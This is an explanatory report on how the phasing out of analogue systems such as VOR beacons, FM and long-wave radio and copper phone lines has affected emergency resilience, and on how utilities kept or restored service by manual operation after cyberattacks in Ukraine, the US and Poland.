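In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, settled on a plan to close about 300 of its 896 VOR beacons in stages and keep about 590 as a "minimum operational network". The FAA based this network on what a pilot would need after losing GPS. Across most of the contiguous United States, an aircraft at 5,000 feet above the ground should be able to receive a VOR almost everywhere. It should also have an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) where it can land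 on instruments without GPS. In the western mountains, where the ground blocks signals, the FAA planned to keep nearly all the beacons.

The plan mainly protects smaller aircraft that fly in cloud. Most airliners can also find their position by measuring distances to pairs of ground beacons, but many light aircraft lack the equipment. Closing every VOR would have left those aircraft unable to navigate to a safe landing in cloud if GPS failed. The plan avoids this without paying to maintain and replace all the ageing beacons, which pilots seldom need on a normal day.

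The FAA had concluded that Loran-C was, in theory, the best backup for GPS, according to *An evaluation of eLoran as a backup to GPS*. It later chose VOR because aircraft already carried VOR receivers, pilots knew how to use them, and the FAA both ran the beacons and was responsible for flight safety. Loran-C had neither many users nor an owner with such a clear responsibility. However, VOR does not provide a backup for ships or mobile phone networks.

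The rule also made it possible to shrink the network without losing its purpose, because anyone proposing to close a beacon could check whether the remaining ones still met the standard. The American government had no equivalent test when it made its decision on Loran-C, because it had not said which services had to survive a loss of GPS, or for how long.

### FM, AM and long wave

Analogue broadcasting has far more users than Loran-C had, and closing it affects how governments reach people in an emergency. Norway was the first country to end national FM broadcasting. It moved the national stations to digital audio broadcasting (DAB) region by region between January and December 2017, while many small local stations stayed on FM. The government estimated that transmitting a national channel cost eight times as much on FM as on DAB. One DAB transmitter carries many channels, which is useful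 in Norway because its mountains and fjords make many transmitters necessary.

Like FM radios, battery-powered DAB radios work in a power cut as long as the transmitter has electricity, and Norway's civil protection authority recommends that households keep one. The FM closure mainly reduced the number of radios that could receive the national stations. About two million cars had no DAB radio when it began, and FM sets in kitchens, cabins and cupboards also lost those stations. Digital reception also tends to cut out where a weak FM signal would be noisy but intelligible, which can matter to someone trying to follow instructions.

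Switzerland's public broadcaster, SRG, stopped broadcasting on FM on 31 December 2024. It had said that fewer than one listener in ten relied on FM alone, and that it made little sense to renew the transmitters for them. Private stations were due to follow by the end of 2026. SRG's audience fell after the switch, and private broadcasters campaigned against the deadline. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to let FM continue after 2026.

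The share of people who listened only to FM was a poor guide to what would happen when FM stations closed. Someone who used DAB at home and FM in the car counted as a digital listener, but could still lose radio in the car. For warnings, the useful figure is how many people could hear a particular station during a power cut, wherever they were. The Swiss authorities had also relied on specially protected FM transmitters to reach people sheltering in basements. Those transmitters are useful only while people own FM receivers and remember how to tune them.

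The BBC has been withdrawing from long wave, a low-frequency band in which one transmitter can cover much of a country. In 2024 it ended the separate long-wave programmes on Radio 4, its main speech station, as a step towards closing the service. Few people still own a long-wave set, and listeners can get Radio 4 on FM, on DAB and online, so the BBC loses little of its normal audience, but it gives up the ability to reach a very large area from a few sites.

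The long-wave signal also carried coded instructions that switched electricity meters between cheap and standard rates and, in many homes, turned on storage heaters or hot water. Energy companies had to replace these meters before the instructions stopped, and began a phased shutdown in the summer of 2025. As with copper phone lines, part of the cost of retiring long wave fell on organisations that had built other services on it.

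In the United States, the dispute is about receivers in cars. Some carmakers have dropped AM radio, particularly from electric models, whose motors and power electronics interfere with reception. The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require carmakers to include AM radio as standard equipment at no extra charge. A Senate committee approved the bill in February 2025, and a House committee approved it by 50 votes to 1 in September.

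Supporters of keeping AM radio in cars point to a federal network of 77 radio stations, many of them AM, that have backup power and communications and together can reach about 90% of the population. A car radio runs on a large battery, so it can pick up those stations when the house has no electricity. Carmakers reply that shielding against interference costs money and that most people now get warnings on their phones.

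Phones are better for the first alert because they can make a noise at night, whereas a radio warns only people who are already listening. But phone alerts need working masts, and a short alert leaves people wanting to know which road is open or where to find water. Broadcasters can keep answering such questions, as they did for people with battery radios during the Iberian blackout of April 2025. A government that plans to rely on phones for the alert still needs some way to give people this further information.

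### Old transmitters and false signals

Keeping an old station on the air can be difficult even when listeners want it. In 2011 British newspapers reported that the BBC's main long-wave transmitter, at Droitwich in the English Midlands, depended on a pair of metre-high glass valves that nobody made any more. The BBC had reportedly bought the world's remaining supply of fewer than ten. High-power transmitters also use a lot of electricity, however few people are listening. As the audience shrinks, the cost per listener rises until the money seems better spent elsewhere.

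A government could treat an analogue station as emergency equipment and pay for it separately, but it would also have to count the cost of receivers. Buying battery-powered DAB sets for the households most at risk might protect more people than keeping an analogue transmitter whose signal few of them can receive. The better choice depends on local coverage and how long the digital transmitters can run without mains power.

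Simple radio systems also tend to accept any signal in the right form, because they cannot check who sent it. A person who hears a strange voice on a familiar station may become suspicious, but there is no such safeguard when equipment responds to a signal automatically, as it did on Poland's railways.

On the evening of 25 August 2023, false emergency signals on the railway's analogue radio stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More trains stopped in other parts of the country over the next few days. Nobody was hurt, but passengers and freight were delayed. Police arrested two Polish men in the eastern city of Białystok.

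The system had worked as intended. It lets railway staff stop every train in an area at once to prevent a collision, and its designers considered an unnecessary stop much less dangerous than a missed one. This was sensible when the main worry was an accident, but it meant that anyone willing to send a false command could easily disrupt trains. Switching the function off would have prevented false stops but also removed the protection against collisions.

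Poland's railway infrastructure company plans to replace the analogue radio with GSM-R, a digital mobile phone system for railways that encrypts traffic and checks which devices are using it. This should make false commands much harder to send, but train radio will then depend on a network of masts, data links and switching centres that all need power. GSM-R is also ageing, and European railways are already preparing its successor.

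## 2012 to 2018: Hurricane Sandy and the first US rules on replacing copper

Hurricane Sandy wrecked much of the copper phone network on Fire Island, a narrow barrier island off Long Island in New York, in late October 2012. Verizon, the only landline company there, decided not to rebuild it, without the years of planning that preceded most of the radio closures. Verizon said the decision affected only about 500 customers, but it raised questions that federal regulators spent the next five years writing rules to address.

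Verizon told New York's utility regulator about the damage in *Proposed Amendments to Verizon New York Inc. Tariff PSC No. 1* (Clemons, 2013). About 40% of its 2,700 lines on the western part of the island were defective after the storm. Sandy had also badly damaged all five cables linking that part to the mainland. Instead of new copper, Verizon offered Voice Link, a box the size of a small router that connected a home's phone sockets to the mobile network. Customers kept their handsets and numbers.

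Verizon had sensible reasons not to install new copper. It was expensive, another hurricane could destroy it, and many customers would have waited months for service. Most calls on the island already went over mobile phones. But Verizon promised to keep repairing copper for firehouses, police stations and municipal buildings that needed it, which suggests it did not consider Voice Link a full substitute.

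### What Voice Link could not do

In *Comments Invited on Application of Verizon New Jersey Inc* (2013), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, listed the known shortcomings of Verizon's Voice Link service. Voice Link did not provide broadband or work with medical alert systems or credit card machines. Verizon acknowledged that burglar alarms and fax machines might not work either. Many of these devices send tones down the line, and mobile networks compress sound in ways that suit speech but can garble tones. Verizon also warned in Voice Link's terms of service that congestion could affect calls to 911, the US emergency number.

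Voice Link ran on mains electricity, with a rechargeable battery for power cuts. The battery lasted 36 hours on standby but only two to two and a half hours during calls. *New York officials protest Verizon's Voice Link*, an article on the telecom union website Speed Matters, wrongly lists backup power among the things the service lacked. The service was still vulnerable in long power cuts, because the customer had to recharge or replace the battery and the mobile mast needed power too.

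In May 2013 the state regulator let Verizon use Voice Link on western Fire Island as a trial, with a report due by 1 November. Verizon had also proposed terms that would have let it offer only wireless service wherever it could show that this was "reasonable". Fierce Telecom's *Verizon's NY Voice Link drive faces heat from AARP* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, objected that these terms could end traditional service anywhere in the state. The regulator suspended those terms.

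In June the state's attorney general alleged that Verizon was installing Voice Link in the Catskill Mountains anyway. *Emergency Petition of New York Attorney General Eric T. Schneiderman* (Schneiderman, 2013) relied on union reports and two customer complaints. One customer swore that Verizon staff had twice urged him to accept Voice Link because the line at his summer home was not working properly. After he refused, a technician repaired the wiring in a few minutes.

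One affidavit cannot establish a company-wide practice, but it gives regulators a reason to check claims that copper is beyond repair. Stop the Cap!, a consumer campaign site, reported in *N.Y. Regulator Rules Details About Verizon's Landline Network Are Not Confidential* (2013) that some Fire Island residents said part of the damage there was older than the storm. Verizon itself called the network "historically troublesome". A company has less reason to maintain copper lines if it is allowed to abandon them once they fail.

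### Fibre for the island

Over the summer, customers complained of dropped calls, poor sound and a lack of affordable broadband. On 10 September 2013, Verizon announced it would bring fibre to western Fire Island, with Voice Link as an option. The next day it asked the state to drop the case, as Stop the Cap!'s *Verizon Officially Ends Request to Make Voice Link Sole Landline Replacement* (2013) reported.

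A Verizon executive said the company changed its plan for Fire Island because unhappy customers there, unlike those elsewhere, could not switch to another company. The island had no cable service, and "there is no place else", he said in Consumerist's *Verizon Decides To Not Force Sub-Par Service On New Yorkers* (2013). The state regulator's chairwoman credited the number and passion of the public comments, according to Newsday's *State commission praises Verizon's new plan for Fire Island*. The decision did not extend to the Catskills or to the parts of New Jersey where Verizon was also replacing copper with Voice Link, according to eWeek's *Verizon Concedes to Build Fire Island a New Fiber Network*.

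Fibre met the demand for broadband and withstands seawater better than copper. But it did not restore the power that copper lines had supplied to phones, so the islanders' victory did little to solve the problem of long power cuts.

### Notice for the wire, permission for the service

American federal rules treated the copper wire and the phone service separately. A company could replace its copper with fibre without approval if it gave notice and did not discontinue, reduce or impair any service. In 2015 the FCC raised the minimum notice to other carriers connected to the network from three months to six, according to TelecomTV's *FCC Modernizes Rules to Encourage Technology Transitions*.

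Section 214(a) of the Communications Act required a company to get the FCC's permission before ending a service or making it worse. The FCC had to decide whether the change would harm "public convenience and necessity". It considered the company's cost of continuing the service, the need for the service and for the particular facilities, the alternatives, and any increase in price.

A company with market power that applied to end a service was approved automatically 60 days after the FCC published the application, unless the FCC intervened. In June 2013, more than seven months after the storm, Verizon applied to end its damaged services on Fire Island, and approval would have followed on 27 August. The FCC suspended the automatic approval on 14 August, after receiving more than 70 comments, several of which questioned whether Voice Link was a suitable replacement (*Applications of Verizon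 New Jersey Inc. and Verizon New York Inc*, 2013).

The number of customers counted as losing service also depended on how the service was legally defined. Verizon filed a separate application to end three specialised services, including a telegraph-grade line, on the New Jersey barrier islands, and counted seven customers. In their *Initial Comments* (2013), three consumer advocacy organisations, the New Jersey Division of Rate Counsel, NASUCA and TURN, pointed to more than 1,400 residents who could no longer get an ordinary Verizon landline. Verizon had not asked New Jersey's regulator to release it from its duty to provide local service. The advocates also asked why Verizon could not restore its network when other utilities in the same places had restored theirs.

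### The 2015 rule on backup power

Neither control dealt directly with homes that moved to fibre or cable and lost line power without noticing. The FCC addressed this on 6 August 2015 in *Ensuring Continuity of 911 Communications*, which found that many customers did not know they had to act themselves to keep a dial tone in a power cut.

The rule covered fixed home phone services that ran over the provider's own network and had no line power. These included cable and fibre phone service, and wireless boxes such as Voice Link when companies sold them as landline replacements. It left out mobile phones and calling apps that ran over another company's broadband.

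Providers had to offer every new customer backup power that would keep the service ready for 911 calls for at least eight hours. According to the Federal Register (2015), this duty began on 16 February 2016, or on 11 August 2016 for providers with fewer than 100,000 lines. From 13 February 2019, providers also had to offer a 24-hour option. The backup had to power all the equipment needed for a 911 call that the provider had installed in the home, but not a cordless phone the customer had bought.

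In November 2014, the FCC proposed making providers responsible for backup power during the first eight hours of an outage. The weaker final rule required them to offer and explain the backup, and to install it only if a customer ordered it. Customers decided whether to buy it and paid for it themselves.

The explanation had to come at the point of sale and then once a year until 1 September 2025. It had to cover how long the backup would last, what would stop working, how to test and store the battery, and where to get a replacement. The FCC thought ten years would be long enough for people to stop expecting a home phone to work in a power cut.

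Both time requirements referred to standby. Voice Link's battery, which came with the box, exceeded even the 24-hour requirement but allowed only about two hours of talking. The standby requirement was reasonable for a household that needed to make one emergency call, but much less useful to someone who had to stay on the line or keep calling relatives through a long storm.

### The petition for a battery in every home

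In November 2015, ten consumer and public-interest groups asked the FCC to require providers to supply backup power to every customer and spread the cost across all customers' bills. One of the groups was the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates (NASUCA), which had also objected in the Verizon case. They argued that some people would otherwise go without because they were short of money or did not think ahead, and that buying in bulk would make the equipment cheaper. An association of fire chiefs supported them. Phone, cable and fibre trade groups were among the opponents.

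In August 2016, the FCC dismissed the petition as a repeat of earlier arguments, but also responded to those arguments, in *Ensuring Continuity of 911 Communications* (2016). It accepted that backup power could save lives only if people chose to get it, but many customers had already turned it down, some because they relied on mobile phones and others because they had only cordless handsets. Supplying batteries to all of them would cost more in total, even if each battery became cheaper. The groups had not estimated the saving, and providers were already selling batteries for about $35 to $40.

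The point about cordless phones is strong, because a universal mandate would have meant paying for many batteries in homes with no handset that could use them. The argument from mobile phones is weaker, because a long power cut can also disable the masts. The FCC's appeal to informed choice is hard to reconcile with its own finding, a year earlier, that many customers did not know they had a choice.

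The United States had 63 million VoIP subscriptions at the end of 2016, so a $35 backup battery for each would have cost about $2.2 billion. That figure probably overstates the cost of an eight-hour mandate, since the count included services that the rule did not cover and some homes already had batteries. If a battery lasted five years, the cost would be about 58 cents a month per subscription. Whether that was worth paying depends on how many homes had a corded phone and no other way to call for help, which the FCC did not estimate.

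There appears to be no published count of how many customers bought a backup. The FCC said only that people "often" declined, citing comments from the cable industry's trade association and Verizon. Even sales figures would overstate the protection, because a battery helps only if it still holds a charge and someone has plugged in a corded phone. The rule gave new customers the right to buy backup power and to be told about it, but it did not ensure that any home had it. Britain's 2018 rule was that customers who depended on their landline should get at least an hour of backup for free.

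### The Adequate Replacement Test of 2016

The FCC also tried to settle in advance the argument it had faced over Voice Link. In July 2016 it adopted the Adequate Replacement Test, set out in FCC's *Technology Transitions* (2016), for companies that wanted automatic approval to end a traditional phone service and move customers to a newer technology. A single replacement had to meet all three criteria:

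1. **Network and service quality.** Calls had to be about as good as before, the service had to be available about as reliably, and it had to cover the whole affected area. The company could prove quality by meeting set benchmarks, for example on lost data. If it missed one, it could still argue that performance was similar overall.
2. **Critical uses.** The company had to certify that the service met existing rules or industry standards for 911 calls, network security and access for people with disabilities.
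3. **Compatibility.** The service had to work with a fixed list of applications and functions that customers relied on. This was the criterion for devices such as alarms and medical monitors.

The replacement could come from another company, but customers could not be required to combine several services to get it. A company that had passed once could reuse its test results for a similar service elsewhere, unless objectors produced substantial evidence that the results did not apply. Speed Matters' *FCC updates service discontinuance rules* concluded that Voice Link would fail. A company whose replacement failed lost automatic approval but could still seek approval through a fuller review.

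The test protected devices much better than it protected line power. Its second criterion relied on existing rules, and a company could satisfy the main federal rule on power in the home, from 2015, by offering a battery for sale. A fibre phone could therefore probably pass without any battery in the customer's house.

The test did not cover traditional data lines. Electric utilities had told the FCC that they used communications networks to monitor the grid and control substations, and that they needed better service than households did. The FCC kept these lines under its older case-by-case review and promised close scrutiny.

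### The Alternative Options Test of 2018

Phone companies had opposed the 2016 metrics, and by 2018 the FCC's chairman was Ajit Pai, who as a commissioner had supported only part of the 2016 order. On 7 June 2018 the FCC added an easier test in *Accelerating Wireline Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) and let companies choose between it and the 2016 test.

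| | Adequate Replacement Test | Alternative Options Test |
|---|---|---|
| Services required | One that meets all three criteria | The company's own VoIP service and another company's voice service |
| Area | All of the affected area | All of the affected area, for both services |
| Proof of call quality | Test results, new or reused | None |
| Alarms and medical devices | Must work with a list of applications | No separate requirement |
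| Automatic approval | After 31 or 60 days, depending on market power | After 31 days |

Under the new test, customers had to be able to get the company's VoIP service without buying broadband separately, and the second service had to come from an unaffiliated provider with its own network. The FCC argued that competition would protect customers and that VoIP services of this kind already had to meet rules on 911 and disability access. It also cited falling demand, as the number of traditional lines was dropping by 12% a year. But it expressly declined to find that the two services were substitutes for every customer's traditional phone service.

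The FCC also dropped its 2016 requirement that companies ending a traditional phone service carry out customer education and outreach. It considered this requirement redundant because companies already had to notify customers and describe the alternatives in their applications. The annual notices about backup power were a separate duty under the 2015 rule.

A choice of providers helps customers whose company charges too much or has poor customer service. It helps much less in a power cut, because cable and fibre phones from rival companies both stop working when the house loses electricity, unless they have batteries. The test required two providers but included no check on whether their services could fail together. The FCC relaxed the test's conditions by waiver in March 2025 (FCC, 2025).

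## Since 2015: cyberattacks test whether utilities can still be run by hand

Electric utilities had told the FCC that they controlled substations over the kind of data line that phone companies wanted to retire. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the controls of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Governments have since urged utilities elsewhere to make sure they can also restore power by hand, although newer substations have fewer controls that a crew can operate manually.

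### What an operator can do at a substation

A substation changes electricity from one voltage to another and joins lines through circuit breakers, which can interrupt a current even during a short circuit. A typical breaker uses energy stored in springs to open and close. A motor winds the closing spring and electrical coils release the mechanism, usually powered by an on-site battery that lasts several hours. If the battery fails, a person can still operate many designs by winding the spring with a crank and releasing it with a mechanical lever.

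Disconnectors sit beside the breakers and isolate equipment so that people can work on it safely. An operator can move them with a handle or crank, but most cannot interrupt a heavy current, and opening one while such a current is flowing draws a dangerous arc.

An older substation also has a control building with a local control panel, where each switch, lamp and meter has its own wires to a piece of equipment. One person there can see which breakers are closed and how much current each line carries. Interlocks made of wired contacts or mechanical keys stop that person from moving a disconnector under load. Another instrument shows whether two live parts of the grid are in step before the operator joins them, because a mismatch can damage generators and transformers.

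The breaker normally has a selector marked "local" and "remote". In older wiring, turning it to "local" breaks the circuit that carries commands from the control centre, so no remote command can reach the breaker. On newer equipment, the selector may only report its position to a controller, whose software determines which commands are carried out. This kind of selector gives no protection if an attacker has taken over the controller.

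Remote control let utilities stop staffing most substations decades ago, so workers must now drive to the site to use any of these controls. Since the 2000s, a family of engineering standards called IEC 61850 has also let designers replace much of the wiring inside substations. In a fully digital substation, a box beside each breaker turns measurements into data and sends them over optical fibre. Commands to open or close the breaker also travel over fibre, and a few fibres replace hundreds of copper wires.

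| Task | Hardwired substation | Fully digital substation |
|---|---|---|
| Open or close a breaker at its own cabinet | Switch, crank or lever | Usually the same |
| Open or close it from the control building | Panel switch wired to the breaker | Screen or relay buttons, through the network |
| Read current and voltage | Meters with their own wires | Screen fed by the network |
| Prevent unsafe switching | Wired contacts or mechanical keys | Mostly software, sometimes keys as well |
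| Check that two live sections are in step | Wired instrument or relay | Software in a relay |

New substation designs tend to keep the controls on the breaker but drop the local panel that made those controls reasonably safe to use. If the network fails, an operator can still close a breaker but may not know what is on the other side of it. Some utilities keep a small hardwired panel for this reason. Grid regulators have generally not required one, whereas nuclear regulators require controls that a shared software fault cannot disable.

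The digital design also has safety advantages that probably make the substation a safer place to work on most days. It checks itself continuously, so a broken fibre raises an alarm at once, while a broken copper wire without such monitoring can go unnoticed until a breaker has to open. It also keeps the measuring circuits' hazardous voltages out of the control building.

### Ukraine, December 2015

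The Ukrainian companies still had substations that staff could operate on site. The attack began at about 15:35, and one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry. US government investigators, quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages*, put the number of customers affected at 225,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that more than 230,000 residents lost power, for up to six hours in some areas. The number of people affected was probably higher than either figure, since one customer is usually a whole household or business.

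The breakers had opened but were undamaged, so the physical part of the repair was simple. OT Security Notes' *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026), a set of university course notes, describes how crews travelled to each substation and closed the breakers there. The dispatch centre also had to switch from automatic to manual mode, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre.

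The attack also hit systems that might have helped the companies recover. Intruders had tampered with backup power supplies, wiped workstations and disabled the converters that linked substations to the control centres. A backup supply is not independent of the control centre it serves if the same intruder can reach both. Fake calls jammed the companies' call centres, so even customers with working phone lines could not get through to report where the power was off.

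Remote control took much longer to restore than electricity. When the US investigators published their findings two months later, all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". Wired reported in March 2016 that workers were still operating breakers by hand, because equipment at 16 substations no longer responded to remote commands. According to OT Security Notes, the computer systems took months to recover fully. The companies could supply their customers during that time, but they had to send somebody to the site for any new fault.

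A second attack in December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv. Engineers at the national transmission company switched to manual control and restored the supply in just over an hour.

### Could a more automated grid do this?

Experts interviewed by Wired doubted that American utilities would have recovered as quickly as Ukraine's, because many of their control systems had no manual backup. The US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources similarly observed, in its report on the *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), that the attack "could well have been worse" and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

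This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many American substations a crew could run without the control network. The claim probably also exaggerates how much the breakers differ, since most high-voltage breakers in both countries can be operated at the cabinet. An automated utility is more likely to lack enough people within driving distance, meters that work without the network, and a way for crews to talk to each other.

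Crews operating a grid by hand need someone with a view of the whole network to tell them which breaker to close next. Otherwise, they may energise a line that colleagues are repairing or connect more demand than the supply can carry. They therefore need a phone or radio that works in a blackout. If a utility has replaced its copper lines and analogue radio with services that need mains power, its crews may be unable to coordinate even if its manual controls still work.

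### A pipeline that stopped and pumps that kept going

Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel in May 2021, although there was no known damage to its pumps or valves. The company carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, through some 5,500 miles (8,900 kilometres) of pipe. On 7 May it found ransomware on its business computers and shut the pipeline down because it did not know how far the intrusion had spread. By the time it began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, many filling stations in the south-east had run out of fuel.

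On 10 May the company announced that it was running Line 4, between North Carolina and Maryland, under manual control for a limited time while existing stocks lasted. Doing this for the whole pipeline would have been much harder. Petrol, diesel and jet fuel travel through the same pipe in long batches, one behind another, and staff opening valves by hand would still need to know where each batch ended to send it to the right tank.

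A year later, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not prepared adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national effects of the outage. Even before the attack, federal rules required pipeline operators to test, at least once a year, an internal communication plan for running the pipeline manually.

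On 25 November 2023, an alarm alerted the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to an intrusion at a booster station that maintained water pressure for two townships. Staff switched off the automatic system and ran the pumps manually. Customers kept their water, and its quality was unaffected. Also in late 2023, an attack on the same type of equipment in the west of Ireland left about 180 households on a small private scheme without water for two days.

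Water systems can usually tolerate longer delays than electricity grids because they store water in tanks. If a tank holds eight hours' supply, a worker can take an hour to reach the pump without interrupting service. The same delay on an electricity grid means an hour-long blackout for everyone the substation serves. But stored water soon runs out if nobody can restart the pumps, which may be why a small scheme can suffer more than a large one with its own crews.

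### Poland, December 2025

Cyberattacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants during freezing weather and snowstorms. No customers lost electricity or heat.

The attackers damaged controllers in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer see or control those sites remotely, but the farms kept generating, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

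Substations of this type normally have no staff. Each had a local screen showing the condition of the equipment, but the screen got its data from the same controller that linked the site to the distribution company, so someone who drove out to a damaged site could have found the screen useless. In some cases the attackers had also damaged the computer that ran the screen. A local screen like this is useful for routine maintenance but is not an independent backup for remote control.

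In two cases the attackers also disabled a protection relay, the device that detects a short circuit and signals a breaker to open. This was potentially more dangerous than losing remote control. A farm can generate safely for a while without remote control, but a short circuit can destroy a transformer in seconds, much too quickly for a person at a panel to react. Only a second relay or a fuse can act quickly enough to serve as a backup.

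Security software at the larger of the two heat and power plants, which supplies nearly half a million customers, blocked an attempt to destroy data on the plant's computers. But at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the steam turbine and the equipment that treats process water both stopped at about 07:00. This halted the combined production of heat and electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

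The plant's staff started recovery half an hour later by wiping the affected controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and heat and electricity still reached customers. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response but does not explain how the heat supply continued. Such plants often have boilers that can heat water while the turbine is idle.

The people at the site saved the plant mainly by repairing the digital controls, whereas the Ukrainian crews had worked around theirs. They could do this because the plant had usable backup copies. The staff did not know that the attackers could interfere with the repairs. The plant first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by contractors' engineers, who were doing maintenance that day, but the attackers were active in its network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began. Wiping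 the controllers also erased records that investigators needed.

| Case | What still worked | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers that crews could close on site | Power for up to six hours, full remote control for months |
| Colonial, 2021 | Pumps, valves and some manual operation | Most deliveries for five days |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Pumps that staff could run manually | Automatic pressure control at one station |
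| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Generation | Remote control, some local screens and two relays |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Heat and power to customers, saved controller programs | The turbine and water treatment for a short time |

Five cases are too few to show that manual controls generally limit the damage. They are also a skewed sample, because companies may not disclose attacks that their staff handled easily. But the Ukrainian case is strong evidence that hand-operated breakers can shorten a blackout from possibly several days to a few hours when the equipment is intact.

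### An American law on analogue controls

Ukraine's recovery helped persuade American senators to reconsider old-fashioned equipment. They first introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, and it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of that year's defence act. Utility Dive, a trade publication, said the bill was meant to study ways to replace automated systems with "low-tech redundancies".

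The law was less ambitious than that description suggests. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, it ordered the energy secretary to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, which were to work with energy companies on ways to isolate and defend the companies' most critical control systems. The options to evaluate included "analog and nondigital control systems", single-purpose equipment and physical controls. Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports.

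Companies could choose whether to take part. The law barred lawsuits against them for taking part, created no liability for staying out, and gave federal agencies no power to issue new regulations. It also required officials to keep participants' information secret from the public. This secrecy probably made companies more willing to discuss their weaknesses, but it means outsiders cannot check what the laboratories learned.

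The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists four main products: a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, a list of 20 categories of weakness in control systems, model network designs for electricity companies, and a national strategy for what the department calls cyber-informed engineering. None is a published trial comparing analogue with digital controls. In December 2025, six years after the law passed, the department still described its final report as "coming soon".

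The strategy, which the department released in June 2022, does address the idea behind the law. Engineers are to identify the worst physical result a cyberattack could cause and design the plant so that it cannot happen. Their options include manual controls and limits on what digital equipment can do, according to Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle*. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of how the software is controlling the pump.

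A utility can use analogue parts to prevent damage and still be unable to run the plant by hand. A relief valve, for example, prevents an explosion but does not keep the water flowing. Analogue parts are more useful for preventing damage, whereas the Ukrainian crews' success had more to do with restoring service.

### Advice on isolation

Later official advice has concentrated on keeping services running. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a fact sheet published in May 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three other federal bodies, recommends that owners of critical equipment practise and maintain manual operation. It also recommends that they routinely test standby systems, software backups and the ability to run part of a network separately.

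Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, set a more demanding target that October. Its *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to keep providing critical services for three months with their vital systems cut off from the internet and all other networks, and to be able to rebuild those systems quickly.

CISA launched an American initiative with the same name on 5 May 2026, a month after federal agencies confirmed that attacks on industrial equipment were disrupting operations at some water and energy sites. CISA asks companies to assume that an attacker already has some access to their operational technology and that phone, internet and supplier connections may be unreliable. It says they should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, and practise switching to manual operation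 in case isolation fails.

Each company should first decide which customers it must keep supplying, such as hospitals or military bases, and how much they need. This makes the task smaller. A utility that could never run its whole network by hand might still manage the ten substations that supply hospitals and water pumps.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners, including CISA, published more detailed instructions on 28 July. They warn that isolating a system will trigger manual work, because data will stop passing automatically between a utility and its neighbours. They also advise operators to:

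- cut connections in stages, starting with remote workers' access, and decide in advance what would trigger each stage;
- remove hidden dependencies, such as a clock signal that comes from the office network or the internet;
- make sure that nobody can control backup generators and batteries from a less critical network;
- isolate all the vital systems together in a test, because testing one at a time can miss a dependency;
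- keep a paper copy of the plan.

The advice on clocks is there because digital substations use precise time to compare measurements from different places, so an isolated site may need its own clock. The same need for accurate time made eLoran attractive. The advice on generators draws on the experience of the Ukrainian control centres, where the intruders could reach the backup power.

An isolated system also misses security updates, and staff who carry files in on memory sticks may bring in malicious software. The July guidance says full physical isolation may be impractical for companies with many scattered sites, and most electricity networks are spread out in this way. It suggests dedicated fibres where a company has them, and otherwise strong encryption over a phone company's lines. Encryption can stop an attacker from altering commands, but the link will still fail if it loses power.

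### What the law requires

This advice is voluntary. In *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring still expects it to matter, because regulators, insurers and courts may ask after an incident why a company ignored it. The firm sells advice on such questions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right that a company would find it awkward to explain why it ignored a published federal baseline.

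Some related binding rules exist, including the annual test for pipelines and a North American reliability standard called EOP-008. EOP-008 requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to have backup control-centre functions that do not depend on the main centre, and to be able to move to them within two hours. However, the backup can be another computerised control centre, and the standard does not require a switch at any substation.

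These reliability standards also apply mainly to equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. Of the 30 substations that Kyivoblenergo lost, 23 operated at 35 kilovolts, so the standards would generally not cover them. State regulators oversee most local networks at such voltages in the United States, so a utility there might have no federal duty to be able to run them by hand.

### Too slow for a modern grid?

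Security experts were divided when Congress was considering the law (Security Today, 2019). Some welcomed a return to manual operation as a legitimate way to protect the grid, while others expected it to be costly and inefficient. The critics have a good case if manual operation means staffing a whole network for long periods.

If each visit took 90 minutes including the drive, a hypothetical utility with 300 unstaffed substations and 60 crews of two could reach every site in seven and a half hours, so 120 people could restore power in a working day. Keeping two people at every substation around the clock would take about 3,000 people, because each post needs about five to cover a full week of shifts. Borrowing crews from other companies would help less than it does after a storm, because restoring control systems takes training specific to each utility, according to a report quoted by FCW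 (2016), a magazine about government technology.

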